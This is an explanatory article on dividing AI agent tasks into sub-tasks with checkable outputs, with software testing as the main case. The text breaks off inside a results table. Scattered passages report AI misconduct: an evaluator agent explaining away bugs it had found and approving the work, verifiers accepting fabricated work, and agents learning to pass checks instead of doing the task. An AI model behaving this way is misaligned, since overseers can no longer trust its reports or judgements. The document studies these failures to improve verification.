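# Splitting AI Agents' Tasks into Parts with Checkable Outputs, with Multi-Agent Software Testing as the Main Case

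## What does it mean to give an agent's sub-tasks checkable outputs?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose again. With the right tools, an agent can read files, search the web, and write and run code. Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, uses "agent" only for systems where the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for systems where the developer has fixed the path in code. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) uses "workflow" more broadly, for any executable organization of several steps that solves a task, including systems that mix fixed steps with steps the model chooses. A multi-agent workflow divides the steps among several agents, often copies of one model with different instructions and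 tools, which pass messages or files to one another.

An agent may spend hours on a job and deliver one result at the end. If that result is wrong, the agent may have made the mistake dozens of steps earlier, and every later step may depend on that mistake. Developers can guard against this by dividing the job into parts that each end in a concrete output, which a program, another model or a person checks before the next part uses it.

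### Terms

A *sub-task* is a part of a larger task, with its own input and output. The concrete output is called an *artifact*. In software testing, an artifact might be a list of test conditions, a test file or a report of a test run. The A2A Project, which maintains a protocol for agents that exchange work, similarly defines an artifact as a tangible output that an agent generates while processing a task. An agent's message that it has finished is a poor substitute, since the next stage then has nothing to examine.

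A *check* is a procedure that accepts or rejects an artifact. A *checkpoint* is a point in a workflow where work continues only if a check accepts the artifact. Anthropic's guide calls a programmatic check of this kind a "gate". Some software products use "checkpoint" differently. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, it means a saved snapshot of the workflow's state, which is more plainly called a *restore point*. A system can save a restore point after every step without checking whether the step was correct.

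A *handoff* is the passing of an artifact from one agent or stage to the next. The *planner* is the agent or person that divides the task and assigns the parts. A *contract* is a statement, fixed before work starts, of what a sub-task receives, what it must deliver and how someone will check the delivery.

Anthropic described a system with all of these in a March 2026 engineering article. The system builds complete web applications. Given a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games, a planner agent wrote a specification of 16 features and spread them over ten sprints of work. Before each sprint, the coding agent proposed what it would build and how to verify success, and a separate evaluator agent reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a contract. The contract for the level editor sprint had 27 criteria. The agents communicated through files. After the coding agent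 finished, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. If the work scored below the threshold on any grading criterion, the evaluator failed the sprint and sent it back with comments.

A contract specifies what a worker must deliver. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegator also assigns authority and responsibility, and has to judge how far to trust the worker. They would allow delegation only where the outcome can be precisely verified, a rule they call "contract-first decomposition".

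Engineers used both stage reviews and contracts long before language models. In 1976, Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, published a procedure for inspecting designs and code stage by stage, with criteria the work had to meet before it moved on. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer built contracts into the programming language Eiffel. Programmers can specify what must be true when one component calls another and what must be true when the call returns, and the program can check both conditions as it runs.

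### The refund rule

Suppose a shop gives a full refund on goods returned through day 30, half from day 31 through day 60, and nothing afterwards. The shop's program wrongly starts the half refund on day 30.

| Day of return | The rule requires | The program pays |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | full refund | full refund |
| 30 | full refund | half refund |
| 31 | half refund | half refund |
| 60 | half refund | half refund |
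| 61 | nothing | nothing |

The program follows the rule on every day except day 30. A set of tests that covers days 10, 45 and 90 will pass, and so will a much larger set that skips day 30. A test can expose the bug only if it checks for the full refund on day 30.

### Three ways to run the same job

To test this program against the rule, someone has to list the days to try and the refund to expect on each, turn the list into a test file, then run the file and report the results. If an agent misreads "through day 30" while making the list and writes down a half refund for that day, the expected refund will match the bug.

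Suppose a single agent does the whole job and is checked only at the end. It makes the list, writes the file, runs it and reports that every test passed. The overseer, whoever is responsible for accepting the work, sees the report and perhaps a long log, but can't detect the misreading from the number of passes. An overseer who suspects a problem can send the whole job back or search the log for the cause.

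Giving a whole job to one agent has an advantage. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a single-agent system as one in which a single model instance controls one sequential loop, and point out that every step then has access to the full history. When several agents share a job, each must compress what it knows into messages, and some of it gets lost. But a single agent's finished product can look sound from the outside even when it is broken. When Anthropic gave a single agent the request for a game maker, the resulting application looked much as expected until the tester tried to play a game. The characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the connection between their definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing visible in the application showed where.

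Now one agent makes the list, another writes the test file and another runs it, with no checks between them. The agent writing the file receives "day 30: half refund" as part of its instructions and has little reason to doubt it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports experiments that followed a tracer error through groups of agents. In chain workflows, the share of agents that had adopted the error rose step by step.

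In principle, the overseer of such a chain can see more than the overseer of a single agent, because the list and the test file are separate artifacts. But no rule requires anyone to look at them before the final result fails, and working backwards from a failure is hard. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcripts of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. On the longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, the best model named the right step in 39% of cases. The models were better at naming the responsible agent, with a top score of 82%. Scores on these transcripts differ by multiples of about 3.6 percentage points, which suggests a test set of only about 28 transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

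The contents of the record also affect whether a failure can be traced to the step that caused it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs, recording everything each agent received and produced. Even with the full record, an automated investigator found the decisive step in only 30% of cases. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the agents' outputs, the figure fell to 17%. An overseer who keeps only each agent's final messages therefore loses much of the evidence.

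**Several agents, with a checkpoint at each handoff.** Here, a check compares each expected refund in the list of conditions with the wording of the rule before any agent writes a test. It rejects the line for day 30 and returns the list to the agent that made it, which corrects that line. The test file then expects a full refund on day 30, but the program pays half, so the test fails and the shop learns about its bug. The overseer can see which artifact failed which check and have that part redone before other work depends on it.

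All of this assumes that the check compares the output with the rule. A check that only confirms that each line contains a day and an amount would accept the wrong list. When Chen and colleagues assign blame, and a later agent with the explicit duty to catch an error misses it, they count that miss as the decisive failure, because the system could still have recovered until then.

Two recent systems work this way. *Meta-Agent* (2026) presents a system that builds a team of agents from a task description and gives each agent a contract for its inputs and outputs, along with criteria for verifying its work. An output that fails verification is not passed to the next agent. *UCAgent* (2026) applies the idea to testing hardware designs. Its workflow has 31 stages, each with a task description, a set of files to deliver and the programs that check them. The language model cannot move to the next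 stage until the current files pass.

Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of how much the checks help, testing 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, with the same computing budget for each arrangement. The average success rate was 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent agents whose outputs the system joined together without checking, and 46.3% when a coordinating agent cross-checked the others' work before combining it. On these averages, the coordinator made up for almost all of the loss from splitting the work, but it did no better than a single agent and used nearly four times as many turns.

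Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, where separate agents can study filings, news and operations in parallel, the coordinated team scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the team scored 28.2% and the single agent scored 56.8%.

The same study also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The comparison should also be applied to the refund job with caution, because the independent agents worked in parallel, so no agent inherited another's list, and because the coordinator also directed the work, so the recovery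 can't be attributed to its checks alone.

### Why software testing is a revealing case

Software is easier to check than most written work because a computer can run a test file and report within seconds whether each test passed. According to Anthropic's guide, this is one reason agents do well at programming, since they can use the test results as feedback and try again. The guide adds that people still need to review the code, because passing tests do not establish that a solution fits the wider requirements of the system.

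A test is also a check, and it can be wrong. If it expects half a refund on day 30, it passes the shop's faulty program, and if it expects a full refund on day 31, it fails a correct program. Running a test shows only whether the program's output matches what the test expects, and both can contain the same mistake. The tests therefore have to be checked against a source other than the program under test, such as the written refund rule.

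*The Rise of Agentic Testing* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes tests from requirements, existing code or records of past defects. A second agent runs the tests in an isolated environment, and a third reviews and refines them. The second agent also sorts failures into syntax errors, problems with the environment and mismatches between expected and actual results. A syntax error is a fault in the test file, but a mismatch could be the fault of either the program or the test, and the label alone doesn't show which.

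Review is still difficult when a model does it. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator found real bugs, then generated reasons to treat them as unimportant and approved the work. Rewriting its instructions several times made it stricter, but it still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

### Dividing, multiplying and verifying

Discussions of agents often run together three separate ideas: dividing work, using several agents, and verifying work. Each can occur without the other two.

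One agent can divide a job into parts and do them in order, for instance by writing an outline and then the document. Anthropic's guide treats a check between such steps as optional.

Several agents can also work on an undivided task, as in a debate, where they all answer the same question and then discuss their answers. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten sets of problems, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Five of the six scored lower overall than the single agent. The researchers also compared the first expert's answer with the group's final answer in 371 cases from one run of a discussion-based workflow on school mathematics problems. The group changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 36 cases and a wrong answer to a correct one in 6. The agents could change their answers during discussion but had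 no reliable way to reject bad changes.

Work can be verified without first being divided into parts. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) takes several complete attempts at a task, breaks each into claims, runs checks on the claims and selects the attempt with the strongest evidence. Language models propose the checks and review the results, but an ordinary program computes every verdict.

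The distinction matters when someone reports that a "multi-agent system" beat a single agent. Anthropic's multi-agent system built a game maker that worked, while the single agent's did not, but the successful run had a planner, sprints, contracts and a separate evaluator, and it cost over 20 times as much. We can't tell from this comparison alone which of these components mattered. Anthropic later removed components one at a time, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The sprints proved unnecessary, since the coding agent worked coherently on a music production program for more than two hours without them. Anthropic kept the planner because the agent built applications with fewer features without it. It also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the build, where it found that the music program's record button changed state without capturing any sound.

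## What can serve as a check, and what does a pass prove?

Every pass concerns a particular property, which depends on the kind of check. For example, a check that looked only at whether the record button changed state would have accepted the silent recorder in Anthropic's music program. The table below shows these differences using the refund rule and the shop's faulty program, which starts the half refund on day 30 instead of day 31.

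| Check | What a pass establishes | A wrong artifact that would pass | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The artifact has the required fields and layout | A list of conditions with the line "day 30: half refund" | Almost nothing |
| Compilation | The code obeys the rules of its language | The faulty refund program | Seconds of computing |
| Execution against expected results | The program gives the expected output on the inputs tried | The faulty program, tested on days 10, 45 and 90 | Seconds to minutes of computing |
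| Coverage measurement | The tests ran a given share of the code | A test file that runs every line and compares nothing | Slightly more than running the tests |
| Mutation testing | The tests detect the planted faults | Tests that expect half a refund on day 30 | One test run for each planted fault |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input | The faulty program, with a proof that refunds never rise over time | Computing, plus skilled work to state the property |
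| LLM judge | A model found the artifact acceptable | A well-written list that misreads "through day 30" | One or more model calls |
| Human review | A person found the artifact acceptable | A long list with one wrong line that the reviewer skimmed | Minutes or hours of a person's time |

These resource estimates are rough, and the ones for tests leave out the work of writing the tests. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models agent pipelines mathematically, similarly assumes that running an artifact takes fewer resources than sending it to a reviewer.

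### Format checks and compilation

A format check looks for things like required files, fields and permitted values. It takes little computation and can be more reliable than an agent's account of its own work. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for genetic analysis in which a program inspects the files each step leaves on disk. Over 16 runs, the program overruled the model 15 times because the files were valid but the model had not reported success. In six of those cases, the model had used up its allowance of tool calls on work that was already complete. The paper describes the check as structural, not as a deep test of correctness.

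Format checks can also reject good work. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of whether agents report their progress accurately, asked for reports in different formats. At first, the program that read one format required the report to be on its own line, while the program that read another did not, so some of the difference in scores came from the checks rather than the models. After the researchers made the checks equally strict, they still found 147 reports with wrong values.

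Compilation translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it fails if the code breaks the rules of the language. The faulty refund program still compiles, because paying half on day 30 is a legal instruction. Chip designers describe circuits in languages that resemble program code, so their designs can also follow the rules and behave wrongly. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), Liu, Han and colleagues survey 115 systems in which language-model agents help to design chips. For one of these, a repair system called MEIC, the reported pass rate is 93% for syntax but only 78% for fixing how the circuit behaves.

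### Where does the expected result come from?

A test only compares the program's output with an expected output. Testers call the source of the expected output the *test oracle*, and the test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one.

Suppose two agents each write a test for day 30. One reads the shop's code, sees that the half refund starts on that day, and expects half, so its test passes. The other reads the shop's written rule and expects a full refund, so its test fails and exposes the bug. The two tests run the same lines of the program and differ only in the expected refund. If the shop then corrects the program, the test based on the written rule passes, and the test based on the code fails even though the program is now correct.

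Tests derived from code are still useful to programmers who want to reorganize code without changing its behaviour, because they record what the program does now. But they can't show that the behaviour was right to begin with.

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to require that a test fail on the faulty program and pass on the corrected one. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) lists a benchmark, SWT-Bench, that applies this requirement to generated tests. But the check requires a corrected version of the program, which a tester looking for unknown bugs doesn't have.

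The alternative is to start from the requirements. *Requirements-Based Test Generation* (Yang and Huang, 2025) describes methods that build tests from what users need and expect, without access to the source code. The difficulty is then that the wording can be ambiguous. For example, "through day 30" leaves unclear whether day 1 is the day of purchase or the day after. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) reviews 26 studies and warns that language models can write fluent test cases that contradict the requirement. None of the approaches reviewed met all six of the paper's criteria, which include handling ambiguity and controlling this kind of error.

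Liu and colleagues recorded what each chip-design system passes along with its work, which helps show how often agent systems have an outside source to check against. *Checker outputs* are results from tools such as compilers, simulators and proof engines. *Reference inputs* are materials the system receives at the start, such as a trusted model of the circuit's correct behaviour or an existing set of tests.

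| What the systems do | Systems | Report checker outputs | Report reference inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work within one design stage | 36 | 34 | 3 |
| Convert a design for the next stage | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Start from text written by people | 63 | 52 | 2 |

The papers report checker outputs for 91 of the 115 systems and reference inputs for 5. These counts cover only what each paper explicitly mentions, so more systems may have a reference. For all 16 systems in the middle row, the papers report measurements such as speed and area, even where they report no checker output. The systems in the last row start from a specification in English, which a simulator can't compare with a circuit. A person or agent has to turn the specification into expected outputs, and if the agent that designed the circuit also does this, it may repeat any misreading.

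### Checking the tests themselves

Coverage tools record which parts of a program ran during the tests. The faulty refund program has three cases:

```
if day <= 29:       pay the full refund
else if day <= 60:  pay half
else:               pay nothing
```

Tests for days 10, 45 and 90 run every line of this program, so coverage is 100%, but they miss the bug. Coverage would still be 100% if the tests never checked the program's output. Low coverage is more informative, because the tests can't have checked a line they never ran.

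Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests would detect a fault in it. Suppose the shop has corrected the first line to say 30, and its five tests, for days 10, 30, 31, 45 and 90, all pass. A tool now changes `day <= 60` to `day < 60`, so that the program pays nothing on day 60. The five tests still pass. Testers say that this altered program, called a *mutant*, has survived, which points to a missing test at the boundary. If the shop adds a test that expects half a refund on day 60, the test fails on the mutant, or "kills" it.

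Some mutants can't be killed. If days are whole numbers, changing `day <= 60` to `day < 61` makes no difference to any refund. A surviving mutant therefore needs a closer look before anyone concludes that a test is missing.

Mutation testing doesn't solve the oracle problem either. Tests derived from the original faulty program's code might expect a full refund on day 29, half on days 30 and 60, and nothing on day 61. These tests kill every mutant that moves either boundary by one day, including the one that changes 29 to 30, which is the correct program. A high mutation score means that the tests detect changes in the program, whether or not their expected results are right.

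### Tests written without seeing the code

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines requirements with mutation testing. Its benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, contains 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects in five programming languages. Each requirement describes one behaviour as a short scenario with a starting state, an event and an expected outcome. The benchmark also includes the test that the project's developers wrote for each scenario, but the agents don't see it.

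An agent receives the requirement, the declarations of the most important functions, and a copy of the project in which placeholders replace the code that implements the behaviour. In a stricter version, placeholders replace all the production code. Either way, the agent can't copy the expected result from the program. The researchers then run the agent's test on the real program. If it passes, they run it on mutants, and they call it "kill-complete" if it kills every mutant that the developers' test kills.

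Eight combinations of agent software and model were tried on 2,051 of the requirements, excluding near-duplicates. The combination that passed most often, OpenAI's Codex CLI running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote passing tests for 82.8% of the requirements but kill-complete tests for only 33.8%. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest kill-complete rate, 35.9%.

The standard is strict because a generated test must kill every mutant that the developers' test kills, which is about 120 on average. The Codex combination's passing tests reproduced 91% of those kills on average. Even when the researchers relaxed the standard to 95% of the kills, that combination succeeded on only 53.9% of requirements.

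Most of the shortfall came from weak comparisons. Of the Codex combination's passing but incomplete tests, 78% ran code containing a planted fault that the developers' test detects, but still passed. In one project, the requirements mentioned a few fields of a response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. Agents wrote 320 passing tests for those requirements, and only 9 were kill-complete.

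Shortcuts in test setup also weakened tests. One agent built an object directly in its test instead of loading the project's sample file, and the test killed only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test killed. About a tenth of the Codex combination's incomplete tests contained fallbacks that let a step pass whatever the program did.

Spending more did not reliably help. The average cost of writing a test ranged from $0.04 to $1.16, and the most expensive combination was not the best. Clearer requirements helped much more in a small trial. A researcher rewrote 17 requirements to include what the developers' tests checked but the original wording left out, and the number of kill-complete tests from one combination rose from 2 to 14. Because the researcher could see the developers' tests, the trial shows how much the missing information mattered, but not how a team would find it in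 ordinary work.

The benchmark uses one developer-written test as the standard for each requirement, but a test that falls short of it may be valid under a narrower reading of the requirement. Still, a pass shows little about how much a test would catch, because an agent can pass many of these scenarios without comparing anything.

A second study, *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), looked at tests that agents had already contributed to open-source projects. It collected 179,732 test files from code changes proposed by agents and 24,941 from changes proposed by people. The researchers analyzed the Python files with a program that reads code without running it, and compared the human files with an equal-sized random sample of agent files.

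| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions classed as strong | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Kinds of edge-case input per file | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Warning signs of unstable tests per file | 0.41 | 0.30 |

An assertion is the line in a test that states what must be true. The study classes it as strong if it checks for something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it only checks, for instance, whether a value exists. The study's edge-case inputs are zero, minus one, missing values, and empty text or lists. The warning signs are features such as random numbers and file access, which can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next.

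The comparison of assertions is unreliable because the program did not recognize the style of assertion used with pytest, a popular Python testing tool, and it found assertions in only 7% of the human files. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison. The edge-case result is also limited. A test for day 30 of the refund rule would add nothing to the score, because 30 is a boundary only for someone who has read the rule. The paper also reports no results from running the tests repeatedly, so the last row counts suspicious code and doesn't measure how often tests gave unstable results.

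### Formal proof

A formal proof covers all inputs, while tests try only particular ones, but a proof can still miss a bug. Suppose a proof tool establishes that returning goods later never increases the refund. This is true of both the correct and the faulty program, on every possible day. To expose the bug, someone has to state the part of the rule that the faulty program breaks, which is that the refund equals the full price on every day through day 30. The tool would then fail to prove it and could give day 30 as a counterexample.

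A proof is therefore only as useful as the properties someone chose to state. Liu and colleagues describe ChatSVA, a system that turns written chip specifications into properties for a proof tool to check. They report 96% functional correctness for its properties, which cover only 82.5% of the intended functions. Even if a proof tool established every property, the remaining functions could still be wrong.

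### Model judges and human reviewers

Some requirements are hard to write as rules that a program can apply. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for building benchmarks, checks its own output for 14 kinds of error. Ordinary code detects the nine that depend on formal properties such as dates and database contents. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, looks for the other five, whose requirements are written in plain language. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in verification, uses a judge only for questions that ordinary code can't answer. The controlling software enforces the judge's verdict, but the design doesn't assume that the judge is reliable.

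The reliability of judges varies with the question. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* cites a 2026 result in which LLM judges assessing this kind of status report scored at most 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Giving the judges the correct specification did not help.

Judges also need to know what to look at. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs, including 44 in which a verifier approved wrong work. In those 44 runs, the original errors included 16 bad decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted handoffs. To catch these errors, a verifier would have had to check different things, such as where a claimed fact came from or whether the task was the one the user had asked for. In 72% of all the failed runs, something recorded before the failure contradicted the error, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

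*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compares an LLM judge with an automated release gate for a multi-agent marketing assistant. The gate uses a set of programmed checks to decide whether a new version can be released. The checks measure whether the assistant completes its tasks, keeps track of context, responds quickly, handles unsafe requests and cites its sources. Maiorano took 60 test cases, 20 that had failed the gate's checks and 40 that had passed, and asked the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to accept or reject each response without showing it the gate's verdict.

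| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gate passed | 31 | 9 |
| Gate failed | 13 | 7 |

The two agreed on 38 of the 60 cases, or 63%. Both accepted most cases, so they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The gate and the judge checked different things, so the low figure doesn't show that the judge performed badly. Of the 20 failures the gate recorded, 16 were responses that took too long and 4 were faults such as sending a request to the wrong agent. The judge was given only the text of the response, where these faults don't appear. It rejected responses that had passed the gate but were cut off, described features that don't exist or were in the wrong language. A team that used only one of these checks would miss the faults the other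 one finds.

Two human evaluators, who also worked without seeing the gate's verdicts, agreed with each other on 83% of the cases (kappa 0.36). The judge's kappa was 0.44 with one of them and 0.15 with the other. With only two people, 60 cases and a judge model from 2025, these results can't be used to rank models against human reviewers, but they do show that one reviewer's approval may depend on which reviewer a team asks.

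### How likely is an accepted artifact to be correct?

Any of these checks can be wrong, so it helps to work out how much a pass should raise our confidence. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *a* the chance that the check accepts a correct attempt, and *f* the false-pass rate, which is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *pa*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*.

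Now suppose that the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, and that the attempts are independent, so that one attempt's result doesn't change the chances for the next. Rejected attempts then drop out of the calculation. The chance that the accepted artifact is correct is the share of acceptances that are correct:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.2, this is 0.882 / 0.902, or about 0.978. The check reduces the chance of a wrong result from 10% to about 2%. If *f* = 1, meaning the check accepts every wrong artifact, the probability is 0.882 / 0.982, or about 0.898. That is slightly worse than the 0.9 we would get with no check, because this check rejects only correct artifacts.

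A check helps only if *a* is greater than *f*. The odds that an accepted artifact is correct equal the original odds multiplied by *a*/*f*. In the example, the check turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 44 to 1. If the agent were right only half the time, the same check would give odds of 4.9 to 1, so about one accepted artifact in six would be wrong.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same result and adds that the expected number of attempts, about 1.1 here, is one divided by the chance that an attempt is accepted. More retries don't fix a poor check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that draw new solutions until one passes a set of tests. They show that resampling can't lower the probability of a false pass, so this probability limits accuracy however much computing power is available. When they penalized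 wrong acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The independence assumption is often false. An agent that misreads "through day 30" once will probably misread it again, so *p* may be close to zero for that line even if the agent is right 90% of the time overall. When *p* is that low, almost everything the check accepts will be wrong. An agent that learns why its work failed can also start trying to pass the check instead of doing the task.

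### When a check rejects correct work

If a check never accepts wrong work, its false rejections only waste time, since the agent can try again. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, warned that software tests can accept wrong programs as well as reject correct ones, and there is now evidence of how often widely used tests reject correct programs.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model proposes a change to the code, and tests check whether it solves the problem. People reviewed the tasks before release to remove faulty ones, and developers of leading models used the scores as a standard measure of progress.

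In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the unaudited tasks, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to have faulty tests.

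Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on specific function names that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for unrelated features, so in both cases a programmer could solve the stated problem and still fail. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it has since audited in a similar way.

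A test that depends on an unstated name does more damage inside a retry loop. Suppose only one correct solution in ten uses the right name, so *a* falls to 0.1, while *p* stays at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2. The agent would need about nine attempts on average to get a solution accepted, and that solution would be correct only 82% of the time, compared with 90% if the team skipped the check and used the first attempt.

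## How is a task divided so that each part can be checked?

Only some ways of dividing a job make it easier to check. Suppose one agent writes refund tests for days 1 to 30 and another for days 31 to 90. Judging either test file is as hard as judging a single file for the whole period. Splitting the job into a list of expected refunds and a test file works better, because anyone can compare the list with the shop's rule.

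### Contract-first decomposition

Tomašev and colleagues make this the basis for dividing tasks. Under their rule of contract-first decomposition, the planner has to keep dividing until the parts fit the available checks. As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Propose a sub-task and describe its output.
2. Ask whether an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof, can judge that output.
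3. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, divide the sub-task again and return to step 2 with each part.
4. If no division helps, assign the sub-task to a person.

The last step combines two parts of the proposal. Under the dividing rule alone, the planner would keep splitting work that never becomes checkable, because the rule has no stopping point for it. In another part of the framework, planners mark some sub-tasks for people. According to the proposal, a highly subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, typically needs a person to specify what counts as good.

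The planner may have to draw up several ways to divide the task and estimate the cost, duration and chance of success of each. It keeps the rejected plans in case the chosen one fails. The planner can skip the procedure for tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant, because negotiating a contract and verifying the result may take more effort than the task is worth.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect some checks to fail. People can disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, and errors may surface long after someone has accepted the work. They propose letting the delegator challenge a result within a fixed period and sending unresolved disputes to a panel of human experts or AI agents.

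The paper proposes all of this but reports no experiment that tests it. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to platforms where people offer their agents' services to outside clients, but they also have not yet built a dataset or run any tests.

### A hard case: a fair summary

Suppose the shop's staff meet to discuss extending the full-refund period from 30 days to 60. The owner, who missed the meeting, asks an agent for a fair summary of the transcript. No program can decide whether a summary is fair, so the planner looks for parts of the job that a program can check.

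| Part | What the agent delivers | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Each quotation, with its place in the transcript | A program searches for the exact words |
| Figures | Each number, with the line it came from | A program compares the numbers, and a reader confirms that they refer to the same thing |
| Coverage | A list of agenda items, each with the sentence that covers it | A program finds items without a sentence |
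| Claims | Each remaining claim, next to the passage that supports it | A person or an LLM judge compares the two |

The comparison in the last row still takes judgement, but the planner can break it into narrower questions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a ten-question checklist for summaries of conversations. The questions include whether the summary credits each opinion to the person who held it, whether it presents a tentative plan as a firm decision, and whether it drops conditions and exceptions. A reader can usually answer one of these questions about a single sentence in the summary by reading only that sentence and the relevant part of the transcript.

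A summary can pass every one of these checks and still be unfair. Say six people spoke at the meeting. Five warned that customers would use goods for two months and then return them, and one thought a longer refund period would attract new customers. The summary has one accurate sentence about the warning and four about the hopeful view. All the quotations and figures are right and every agenda item has its sentence, but the owner will think that the staff liked the idea.

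The planner could require each view to get space in proportion to the number of people who held it, but that would also be unfair if the one supporter had brought sales figures from another branch while the other five were guessing. Someone has to decide which points matter. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a scoring prompt that defines key information as what "a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential", but the judge still has to decide what such a reader would consider essential.

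By the procedure above, this part goes to a person, but the division has made that person's job smaller. They can look at a list of the points the agent included and left out, each with a reference to the transcript, and decide whether the selection and emphasis are right, without also having to look for misquoted numbers.

### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduces and tests VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks together with the plan.

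The planner, a language model, divides the request into sub-tasks and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each sub-task to the ones that use its output and never loop back. Every input and output has a fixed name. In the refund job, one sub-task might deliver `expected_refunds` and the next would list it as an input, so the agent doing the second sub-task would not have to search a long message for the right values.

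For each sub-task, the planner also writes one or more checks. It writes a check in Python if a program can decide whether the output passes. For example, a check might require that the list has an entry for day 30 and that no refund exceeds the price. For other checks, the planner writes a plain-language instruction for an LLM judge.

A second model, the executor, then does the sub-tasks in order. It receives its own instruction and inputs but not the overall task. VeriMAP accepts an output only if all of its checks pass. If one fails, the executor receives the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in total. If the third attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan based on the record of the failure, and work restarts from the beginning. The system stops after five rounds.

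One of the paper's examples shows why it matters what information a check has. The task is to find a value of *x* that never solves the following equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

The executor rearranged the equation to give *a* as a fraction, found that the denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and gave both as answers. Substituting 2 into the original equation gives 16 = 0, which is false for every *a*, so 2 is correct. Substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, which is true for every *a*, so −2 is always a solution and should not have been included. In a simpler system, an LLM judge was given only the result of the previous step and accepted −2. VeriMAP's planner had also supplied the original equation to this step and added a Python check on the result. The check failed, and the executor corrected its answer on the next attempt.

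Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with four simpler systems on five sets of problems. MultiHopRAG contains questions whose answers require combining information from several news articles. HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard are programming tasks, GSM8K is school mathematics, and Olympiads is competition mathematics. The planner was GPT-4.1 and the executor was the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

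| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan without checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan with generic LLM checks | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
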